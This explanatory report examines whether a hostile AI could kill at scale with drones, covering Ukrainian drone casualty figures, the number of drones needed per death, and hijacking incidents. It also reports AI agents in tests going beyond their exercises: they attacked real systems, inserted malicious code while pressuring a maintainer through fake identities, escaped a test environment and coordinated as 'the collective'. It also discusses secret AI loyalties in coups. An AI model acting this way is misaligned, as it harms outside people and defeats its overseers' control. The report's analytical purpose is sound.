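The ministry's count relies on video. Units record each hit in Delta, the Ukrainian army's command software. Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, then checks it. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on drones and other equipment. That gives them a reason to film everything, but also to claim casualties when the footage is unclear, since a soldier who drops to the ground may be dead, wounded or taking cover. But Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, argues in Mukhina (2026), *Ukraine's drone pilots hit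 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, that the real toll is higher than the count because pilots include only the losses they can verify.

Some of the higher percentages quoted for drones measure something other than casualties. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study published by the Australian Army's research centre, attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment losses to drones. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reports an official figure for targets of every kind. The 95 percent figure that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov gave in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, refers to strikes. Drones could make 95 percent of the strikes and cause only 70 percent of the casualties, because many strikes hurt nobody.

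Evidence on Ukrainian losses is much thinner. *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction*, from the American think tank the Institute for the Study of War, cites the Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert Serhiy Beskrestnov. He attributed 70 percent of injuries among soldiers and civilians near the eastern city of Pokrovsk in 2025 to FPV attacks along roads. His data came from one unnamed medical facility and so exclude anyone who died before reaching a doctor.

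None of these figures separates the dead from the wounded. In many earlier wars, roughly one casualty in four was a death. *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Ukrainian commanders now put the share of Russian casualties who die at up to 70 percent. Applying those two shares to the ministry's count gives an estimate of between 75,000 and 210,000 people killed by Ukrainian drones in ten months. Even the lower number is far above the threshold for a mass-casualty event, though a national army took most of a year to kill that many people.

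### How often an attack succeeds

Ukrainian sources typically estimate that 20 to 50 percent of launched FPV drones hit a target, according to *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), a paper in Small Wars Journal. This success rate varies widely between units and parts of the front.

Estimates of the drone hit rate differ partly because people divide by different totals. Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone hits on video in 2025. Molloy says it used more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or about 2.4 million, which gives 34 hits per hundred drones used. Dividing by the number of FPV drones Ukraine manufactured lowers the rate to 27 percent using the Institute for the Study of War's estimate of output, and to 18 percent using Molloy's higher one. This counts drones that sat in a warehouse, broke in transit or went to a training school as failures. Even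 the 34 percent isn't a true success rate, because some drones return and attack again, and several may hit the same target.

Drones that hit their targets also often fail to destroy them. The Small Wars Journal paper models this by multiplying the probabilities that a drone works, survives jamming and gunfire, strikes the target and does enough damage. In the model, 72 percent of FPV drones hit armoured vehicles that have no defences against drones, and 50 percent disable them. Only 19 percent disable better-protected vehicles in an army that can jam drones or shoot them down. The inputs are informed guesses from interviews, footage and public reports, so the results are only illustrations. The success rate is lower still in data from Ukrainian special forces, who needed an average of 10 to 15 FPV drones to stop one heavily modified vehicle, or 7 to 10 percent per drone.

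A soldier on foot lacks a vehicle's armour, so a larger share of hits should cause a casualty. But a soldier can also hide where a vehicle can't, such as indoors or under trees. Two units with identical drones could therefore report very different rates if one attacks infantry and the other vehicles.

### Civilians

The best figures on civilian casualties come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which verifies deaths and injuries and sorts them by weapon. The mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that short-range drones, which include FPV drones, killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026. That was 19 percent of all civilian casualties that month. EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026), which uses the mission's data, reports that these drones caused 562 casualties in September. That was about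 23 percent of the month's total.

Over the longer term, civilian casualties from short-range drones have risen, from 1,754 in 2024 to 3,875 in 2025, according to Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026), which also draws on UN data. These drones' share of civilian casualties reached 30 percent in August 2026. Part of the later decline may be temporary, since the mission suggests that a local ceasefire helped reduce casualties in the southern region of Kherson in October.

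Other weapons still kill more civilians than short-range drones do. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine attributed 177 civilian deaths in October to long-range missiles and drones, which it counts together, and 92 to glide bombs dropped by aircraft. On November 2, bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where people had gathered to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities put the dead at 72, according to the mission's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). That is more than the mission attributed to short-range drones in all of October. A small drone carries far less explosive than a bomb, so it rarely kills many people at once.

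These are minimum figures. The mission has no access to Russian-occupied territory and cannot verify most of the deaths that Russian authorities report there.

In Sudan, drones caused nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths that UN monitors documented in the first ten months of 2026, according to Global Rift. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a Norwegian Refugee Council study of six conflicts, found that drones were now the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of them. Neither side in Sudan manufactures drones by the million, so drones can become the main cause of civilian deaths in a war without an industry like Ukraine's. But we can't tell from drones' share of the deaths how many drones were used.

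### Drones used per death

Ukrainian figures suggest that it took roughly ten drones to score one hit on Russian personnel in 2025. Military Times reports nearly 240,000 such hits that year, against 2.4 million drones used.

This method counts every drone as if it were used to kill soldiers, including drones that attacked vehicles, buildings or other drones. A method more favorable to drones counts only 29 percent of them, because hits on personnel made up 29 percent of all hits. That is about 700,000 drones, or three per hit on personnel. The number of deaths depends on how often those hits killed.

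| Drones counted | If 70 percent of hits kill | If 25 percent of hits kill |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000, in proportion to hits on people | 4 per death | 12 per death |
| All 2.4 million | 14 per death | 40 per death |

The range of 4 to 40 drones per death rests on weak assumptions. It counts each hit as one casualty, although some hits wound nobody and others wound several people. The 70 percent figure is the top of the commanders' range, and they were describing casualties from all weapons. The generous method also gives too few drones per death if drones aimed at people miss more often than drones aimed at buildings. Counting every FPV drone that Molloy says Ukraine could make in a year, instead of the drones it used, would raise the upper end to 75.

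The estimate for civilians is cruder and much higher. Drones strike the Kherson region up to 6,500 times a week, its governor said in Mukhina (2026), *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*. Local officials say Russian attacks kill or injure around 20 people a day, or 140 a week, in the city of Kherson, according to ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026). That makes about 46 drone strikes per casualty. About 15 percent of the civilian casualties in the UN's October figures for short-range drones were deaths, which implies roughly 300 strikes per death.

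That calculation compares a peak week for the whole region with a typical week in its main city. It counts casualties from artillery and bombs as drone casualties, which makes drones look deadlier than they were. It also includes strikes on soldiers and empty buildings, which makes drones look less deadly. The result could easily be several times too high or too low.

Long-range drones fall somewhere in between. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, about two-fifths of them decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). If it launched as many in October 2026, when long-range weapons killed 177 civilians, it used at least 29 drones for each civilian they killed, since missiles caused some of those deaths. Russia was also attacking Ukraine's energy system heavily that month, so many of the drones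 were probably not meant to kill people directly.

### What the counts leave out

Casualty counts record only the weapon that struck last, so they leave out how mines and artillery help drones, for example by slowing vehicles or forcing troops out of strong positions. Relying on video also biases the counts towards drones, because drones film their own attacks, while a mine may kill someone off camera.

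*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 study by the British think tank RUSI, drew on discussions with Ukrainian officers. According to Military Times' summary of the study, drones are not enough on their own and work best with artillery. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, similarly argued that drones had complemented artillery, tanks and infantry without replacing them, and that they couldn't hold ground as soldiers can.

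Attack drones also depend on scout drones to find targets. Molloy says that drones provide 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. A full count of the machines behind each death would include these scout drones, many of which are reused.

Casualty counts also leave out the pilots and supply lines that drone attacks depend on. Because FPV drones are unreliable, a commander would have to plan for about 3,200 of them to be confident of disabling 450 well-protected vehicles, according to a simulation in the Small Wars Journal paper.

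### An attacker that ignores civilian harm

Drones have killed fewer people in these wars than they could have, partly because armies aim many of them at equipment and because the human targets are trained soldiers who expect an attack. An attacker that didn't care whom it killed could aim at civilians, most of whom have no jammers, trenches or training. The Institute for the Study of War warns that other states and armed groups could easily learn the methods Russia uses against civilians.

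Kherson is the closest thing to a test of this argument, because Russian drone pilots there already deliberately attack civilians. A UN commission of inquiry concluded that these attacks were crimes against humanity. Russian fire of all kinds has killed at least 1,502 people in the Kherson region since February 2022, according to local government data obtained by ABC News. That toll is terrible, but low for the number of drones involved.

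One reason is that almost 80 percent of the city's pre-war population of about 283,000 has left, some of them before the drone attacks began. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that driving civilians out is a main purpose of the attacks, since empty towns are easier to capture. Kherson's casualty figures may therefore understate what drones could do to people with nowhere to go. Medical care is another reason. Only about 15 percent of the civilian casualties in the UN's October data died, compared with the commanders' claim of up to 70 percent for Russian soldiers, probably in part because wounded civilians reach a hospital sooner than soldiers at the front.

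The main objection to using the war's figures elsewhere is that drones are so deadly there because of conditions at the front. Thousands of scout and attack drones crowd into a strip that reaches some 15 to 20 kilometres from the front line, and trucks bring more every day. Kherson lies inside that strip, just across a river from Russian forces. Most of the world's cities have no hostile army within range of small drones. Russia has been extending that range, so distance protects cities less than it did, but someone or something still has to deliver each drone. The Small Wars Journal paper concludes that large numbers make up for poor reliability only where supplies flow freely, operators are plentiful and crews can launch often. A hostile AI might not need the operators, but it would still need a steady flow of supplies.

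How much this matters depends on how long the attack lasts. In the first hours of a surprise attack on a crowded city, people would not yet have taken cover, and each drone might kill more often than in Kherson. There is no data on this from recent wars. Over weeks, survivors would shelter or flee while the attacker used up its drones. The estimate of 4 to 40 drones per death is based on an army that had scouts, artillery and daily deliveries, so it would then probably be too low for an attacker without them.

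## Could an AI hijack military drones?

An AI that hijacked an army's drones would not have to build its own. People have interfered with military drones for years, but mostly by stopping them, sending them off course or copying their data. There is no confirmed public case of anyone taking over a fleet of armed drones and fighting with it.

### Four kinds of interference

News reports tend to call every kind of interference "hacking", though some kinds give an attacker much more power than others.

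An attacker can disrupt a drone by cutting its control link or making its equipment fail. Depending on its design, the drone then lands, flies home, continues its mission without an operator or crashes. The owner loses the drone, at least for a while, but the attacker doesn't gain a weapon.

An attacker can also mislead a drone's navigation. The drone still follows its owner's instructions, but it miscalculates its position and ends up in the wrong place. The attacker gains some influence over where the drone comes down, but cannot give it a new mission.

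A spy can read a drone's data, by watching its video or copying its records, without being able to control the drone. The data can show where the drone has been and what its owner is looking for.

If an attacker takes command, the drone accepts the attacker's orders as if they came from its owner. Taking command is usually much harder, because military control systems are supposed to reject orders from unauthorized senders, and the attacker has to know the machine well enough to give orders that work.

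A hostile AI could use all four. Stolen video could help it find people, and disruption could remove drones that defenders would use against it. But it would need command to kill deliberately with other people's drones.

### The public record

In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, an unarmed stealth reconnaissance drone, and showed it on television, apparently almost intact. Iranian officials said their forces had taken control of it electronically. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had misled the drone's navigation system so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody has published evidence that settles the dispute. Even if the engineer was right, Iran only got the drone to land.

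Something similar may be happening in the war in Ukraine. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Lithuania's account of how Russia diverts Ukrainian drones into NATO countries. Russia can send a drone off course by misleading its navigation, without commanding it, and a diverted attack drone can still kill people where it comes down.

Attackers have also intercepted drones' video. In 2009 American officials said that militants in Iraq had done this to American drones, but that there was no sign the militants had controlled any aircraft. In June 2026 an Iran-linked group called Handala claimed to have seen everything FBI drones had filmed for months, according to AFP's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones*. But the SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremists, disputed that the footage Handala published came from hacked drones.

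In the best-documented recent case, hackers broke into Quantum Systems, a Munich company that supplies drones to Ukraine and the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr), in late October 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant summarized the German and British reporting in *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026). The hackers disguised malware as an official update to the flight-planning software for the company's Vector reconnaissance drones. The false update reached servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers before a check caught it. The Bundeswehr then temporarily grounded all its Quantum Systems drones, as 24 Kanal's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026) also reports. German authorities have not identified the attackers.

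Quantum Systems said the attack had failed and there was "no risk" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update*). If the hackers wanted to command the drones, they seem to have failed, since no report describes anyone steering one. But a break-in at one company reached several customers and briefly grounded a whole fleet. The grounding was a precaution, according to Rundschau Online's *Lieferant der Bundeswehr* (2026), so it happened partly because the attack was detected.

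The record probably misses some cases, because armies have reasons to keep successful break-ins secret and an intruder with hidden access has no reason to reveal it. Security audits help fill this gap because they can find weaknesses that no enemy has used yet.

In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the security of American weapons under development. Testers took control of systems with relatively simple tools and went largely unnoticed, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. The officials in charge thought their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. The auditors believed the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every system or tried the full range of threats.

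A follow-up by GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was doing more testing, but that some of its contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when it awarded them. A contractor only has to deliver what the contract specifies. Both audits covered weapons in general and are now at least five years old, so they are weak evidence about any particular drone in service today. But they show that a professional military can buy expensive weapons without knowing how easily someone could break into them.

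### What AI changes

Hijacking drones on a large scale would take an enormous amount of skilled work. Someone would have to find weaknesses in many systems, work out how to exploit them, and stay hidden long enough to prepare. A capable AI could do this work by running many copies of itself, which it would not need to recruit or pay.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI then examined the public evidence on that ability in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a weakness from developing a way to exploit it. The group combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring exploitation, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence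 interval of 3 to 13 months.

The gain in finding weaknesses was less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, which could explain much of the increase. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited software tool. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

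The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos Preview through simulated multi-step cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that AISI could not yet tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In later results that Epoch AI cites, Mythos Preview completed one difficult simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

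The tests that Epoch AI describes cover things like web browsers, operating systems and simulated computer networks, but no drones or other weapons. Drones and the computers that control them use some ordinary software, so part of the models' hacking skill should carry over. But an attacker would also have to understand the specialized parts, which is hard to practise without access to the machine. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, though an army may need longer to update thousands of drones in the field than a company needs to update a browser.

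### Would an AI attack without being told to?

In July 2026 AISI found that models it was testing had attacked real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AI agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

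In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier and gone unnoticed because nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked.

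The Quantum Systems hackers and the AI agent both tried to reach their victims through software that other people would trust, and a check caught the code each time. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The agent was trying to solve the problem the testers had set, so it was not a hostile AI as defined earlier. No one had told it to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the problem look impossible to solve by permitted means. It is also unclear how far the agent treated the outside world as part of the exercise.

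*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that last point by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. An AI that wrongly treated a real drone network as part of a test could therefore do serious damage without aiming to hurt people.

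How often this happens depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent). Anthropic had earlier searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth that the search had missed. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it by mistake. Neither rate measures how an AI would behave inside a military network.

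According to Scientific American, a Meta model that had internet access through a testing error also exploited a weakness at another company. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment on their own and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the failures were different, but in each case "they weren't being monitored."

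The OpenAI case is the most relevant to mass hijacking, because the agents cooperated. Csernatoni (2026) writes in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* that the agents found shared infrastructure for exchanging messages and called their joint effort "the collective". Some agents refused to join what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking". The unauthorized messages had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but the company didn't grasp their significance until a security alert in July. A mass hijacking would also require many copies of an AI to work together for weeks without being stopped. Csernatoni argues that armed forces should act before groups of AI agents enter the chain of command.

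*It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), an opinion article, says armed AI agents are already escaping their armies' control in Ukraine. Its example is the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. But that drone's operators chose to send it without a control link, and there is no evidence that it escaped their control. No public incident has involved an armed AI system breaking into outside systems. The drone had no ability to do this, and the AI agents that did were unarmed.

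### From one drone to a fleet

A hijacking could have three quite different results.

| Result | What the attacker would need | Closest public case |
|---|---|---|
| One hijacked drone | Command of a single machine | The RQ-170, if Iran really controlled it |
| A disabled fleet | A fault that many drones share, or an alarm serious enough to ground them | The Bundeswehr's Quantum Systems drones |
| A fleet that fights for the hijacker | Command of many armed drones that are ready to fly | None |

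One small drone would probably kill few people or none. Based on Ukraine's figures, it takes an estimated 4 to 40 drones to kill one person, so killing 1,000 people would take 4,000 to 40,000. In 2025, Ukraine used 4,000 drones about every 15 hours and 40,000 about every six days, but a hijacker would need them armed, charged and close to people at about the same time. Larger drones that carry missiles could kill more people each, but armies have far fewer of them.

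Disabling a fleet is much easier than commanding one, because an attacker can disable it by making one essential thing fail, such as the flight-planning software, but needs everything to work in order to fight with it. Even a large fleet can therefore yield only a small attack, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose that altered software reaches all 10,000 drones of one type, that 5 percent of them are armed and ready at any moment, and that half of those take off before someone raises the alarm. The attacker then has 250 drones, enough for roughly 6 to 60 deaths at the Ukrainian rate.

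Disabling the defenders' drones could still make a hostile AI much harder to stop if it already had another way to kill, such as a pathogen or its own weapons. An army that relied on drones for most of its firepower would be especially vulnerable.

### What would help or stop a mass seizure?

Shared technology is the strongest reason for concern. Armies save money by buying thousands of identical drones, and different armies buy from the same companies. Those drones may run the same software and get updates from the same source, which is the danger behind RAND's warning about software updates. The Quantum Systems case shows that malicious code can spread through a supplier, though so far it has reached only servers and lasted only until someone checked.

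Many fleets are much less uniform. Ukraine buys drones from hundreds of manufacturers, and its units often modify them. This variety gives good protection against human hackers, who would have to study each system separately. It might protect less against an AI, which could assign copies of itself to study dozens of systems at once.

Isolated networks also slow an attacker down. Many military computers have no permanent connection to the internet, although they still have to receive updates. An attacker who got malicious code inside might be unable to send new orders, as with a drone that has no control link, and would then have to decide what the drones should do perhaps weeks before knowing where they would be.

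Some obstacles are physical. Armies often store small attack drones without batteries or explosives attached, and a crew prepares each one shortly before it flies. An AI can't do this work by hacking, so it would need the crews to do it without realizing whom they were helping. An AI that armies had installed in their own command software might be able to arrange this through false orders, but then it would not need to hijack the drones. This obstacle would weaken if armies started keeping large numbers of drones armed, charged and connected in automatic launchers so that they could react faster.

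The drones' owners can also take them out of service. The Bundeswehr grounded its Quantum Systems drones even though no one had reported losing control of one. After a real attack, commanders would have much stronger reasons to remove batteries, shut down networks and keep crews away from the launchers. Most small drones can fly for less than an hour, so any already in the air would soon run out of power.

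Disconnecting drones is harder during a war. Germany was not fighting anyone when it grounded its fleet, but a Ukrainian commander who grounded every suspect drone might lose soldiers and territory to Russia the same day. Commanders in that position might wait for proof or keep using drones they only half trusted. If a hostile AI timed its attack for a war, more drones would therefore be armed and ready, and their owners would be slower to switch them off.

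## Could an AI gain command through military software?

An AI that an army has installed in its own command software doesn't need to break in, and the soldiers who use it will tend to trust it. There is no public evidence that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) commands armed drones, but these models already analyse intelligence and help propose targets for the American armed forces. A hostile AI in that position could cause deaths by misleading soldiers, well before anyone allowed it to fire a weapon.

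### What frontier models do for armed forces

A model's power in a military system depends on what happens to its output. It may only advise, or it may draft an order that a person must approve. It has the most power if it can send instructions directly to machines.

AI models advise intelligence analysts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that sets out the largely undisputed facts of a dispute described below. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War.) Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations.

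Models come closer to drafting orders when they propose targets. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, a command system from Palantir, used Claude to suggest and rank targets in the war with Iran. The US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" there but said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

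Models also draft plans. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI in which AI agents help military staff write plans and test them in simulated wars. The announcement describes Thunderforge as a tool for planners and says they remain responsible for the result.

Much less is public about tasking, the step that sends an approved job to a unit or weapon. Command software can automate some of this step, but official documents rarely make clear whether a frontier model is involved or ordinary software only forwards what a person has approved.

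A model might come closest to triggering action through drone coordination. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million competition for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for groups of drones. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's part was limited to translating the commander's words. That role gives the model no authority to choose targets, but its output goes to machines, which won't detect a nonsensical instruction the way an analyst might notice a mistake in a report.

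In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that someone could deploy Claude so that it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and then launches a strike. The court was describing a possible use and did not find that anyone had set Claude up this way.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

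The appeals case began with a disagreement over who may set limits on a military AI. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

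In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such terms. When the company refused, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In August the California court ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its criticism. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the court found no evidence that it could. Once the Pentagon was running a model, Anthropic couldn't change it, switch it off or see what users asked it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box"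 AI, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

In September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. The majority relied partly on what Anthropic does before delivery, so it did not need to find a secret way into the deployed model. The company trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's contract terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation then under way. It concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

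The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority replied that what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought the law was about deliberate subversion by deceptive means. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling could make an openly negotiated contract term count as a security threat. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, had instead argued in its brief to the court that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

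The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation for its speech. In passages reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges point out that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, when the company had already been campaigning for limits on AI for years. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

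Neither court considered whether Claude had hostile goals, but the appeals court accepted the premise that the values a developer trains into a model can affect a military operation after the developer has lost all access to the model. Unintended goals could do the same. The law might not cover them, because it defines the risk as something a "person" may do, and no person would have chosen them.

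If Anthropic can't disable a model in the middle of a war, it also can't repair or stop one that has gone wrong. Only the military could do that, and it might take a long time. In the dispute, Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, described Claude as a "common technical substrate" beneath several systems the government relied on, and argued that the government would have been poorly placed to respond if the danger had been real. In an emergency, officials could disconnect a model much faster, but they would lose whatever depended on it, so a commander in the middle of a battle might hesitate, as with suspect drones.

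### Who has to approve an attack?

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The United States still used that wording in November 2026, according to the AFP report *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (Gulf News, 2026). A commander might meet the standard by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

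Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the first version of the policy, told Rodriguez that senior officers often say they want humans "in the loop", but that this is not official policy. France's written policy is stricter. It bans fully autonomous lethal weapons and permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control", but a French admiral told AFP that what counts as appropriate control depends on the system and the situation.

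The loose American standard also affects what companies can promise. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That protection could shrink if the Pentagon changed its policy. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, which should keep them off the weapons. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

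The Pentagon is reorganizing its drone forces. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a separate military service. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it would link soldiers directly with drone makers so that designs could change quickly. An internal memo of November 30, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), sets January 7, 2027 as the deadline for proposing a commander to the president and October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The new command needs legislation, but if Congress doesn't act in time, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Each of the armed services will also create its own branch of the command, according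 to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

Despite its name, this command will be run by people, and no published plan gives an AI authority to command. The organization could still make it easier for an AI to gain that authority. A single organization has good reason to standardize its software, so a hidden problem in a shared model could affect many more weapons. It could also test everything to the same high standard, but Hegseth has emphasized fast adaptation, which leaves less time to test each change.

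International rules are further off. In November 2026, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva decided to develop rules for autonomous weapons. The decision does not yet bind any country, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

The talks may not cover the military software that now includes frontier models. Before the conference, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called its agenda "very narrow" because it left out most military uses of AI, including generating targets. A treaty could therefore ban drones that select their own targets but still allow software that selects targets for a human to approve. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also objected that the report government experts had drafted for the conference placed no responsibility on the companies that build the systems.

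### Why speed might push people out

Scharre thinks competition could gradually push armies to automate decisions they would rather leave to people. If one side's machines react faster than humans can, its enemy must automate too or accept a disadvantage. He cites Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked what the United States would do if its rivals adopted "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster.

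Armies adopted automatic modes for missile defence decades ago because incoming missiles can arrive too quickly for a crew to react. They have rarely used these modes in combat, and Scharre mentions accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot system fired on friendly aircraft. He expects the area under machine control to grow until thousands of drones on each side respond to one another along an entire front. Commanders would then be like coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general plan but cannot intervene in each move.

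He compares the danger to flash crashes, in which automated trading makes share prices collapse within minutes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when that happens, but nobody would have the authority to stop both sides in a "flash war".

Scharre predicted in October 2025 that all this would take decades. At the time, most drones in Ukraine were remotely controlled and did not coordinate with one another. He also thinks armies change slowly because they can't know what works until they fight, that many officers distrust AI for good reasons, and that human judgement may stay useful even if AI becomes better at many tasks. A faster army can also lose if it makes worse decisions.

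Nine months after the interview, an autonomous Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. The forecast was about whole armies, which would need new machines, training and organization, so this small trial doesn't refute it. Software for choosing targets could spread faster, because an army can install it without building a robot force first. Scharre expects AI to take over cyberwarfare first, partly because cyberwarfare isn't limited by logistics. Planning and analysis are also largely free of that limit. People might therefore lose real control over the choice of targets while they still fly most of the drones.

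### Soldiers can refuse

Every army that depends on people gives them some chance to disobey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its members refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

A person who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI systems and robots replaced these people, a small group could seize power without persuading anyone. The AIs might be openly loyal to a leader, or someone might have given them a secret loyalty during development. A few people might also have sole access to the most powerful systems.

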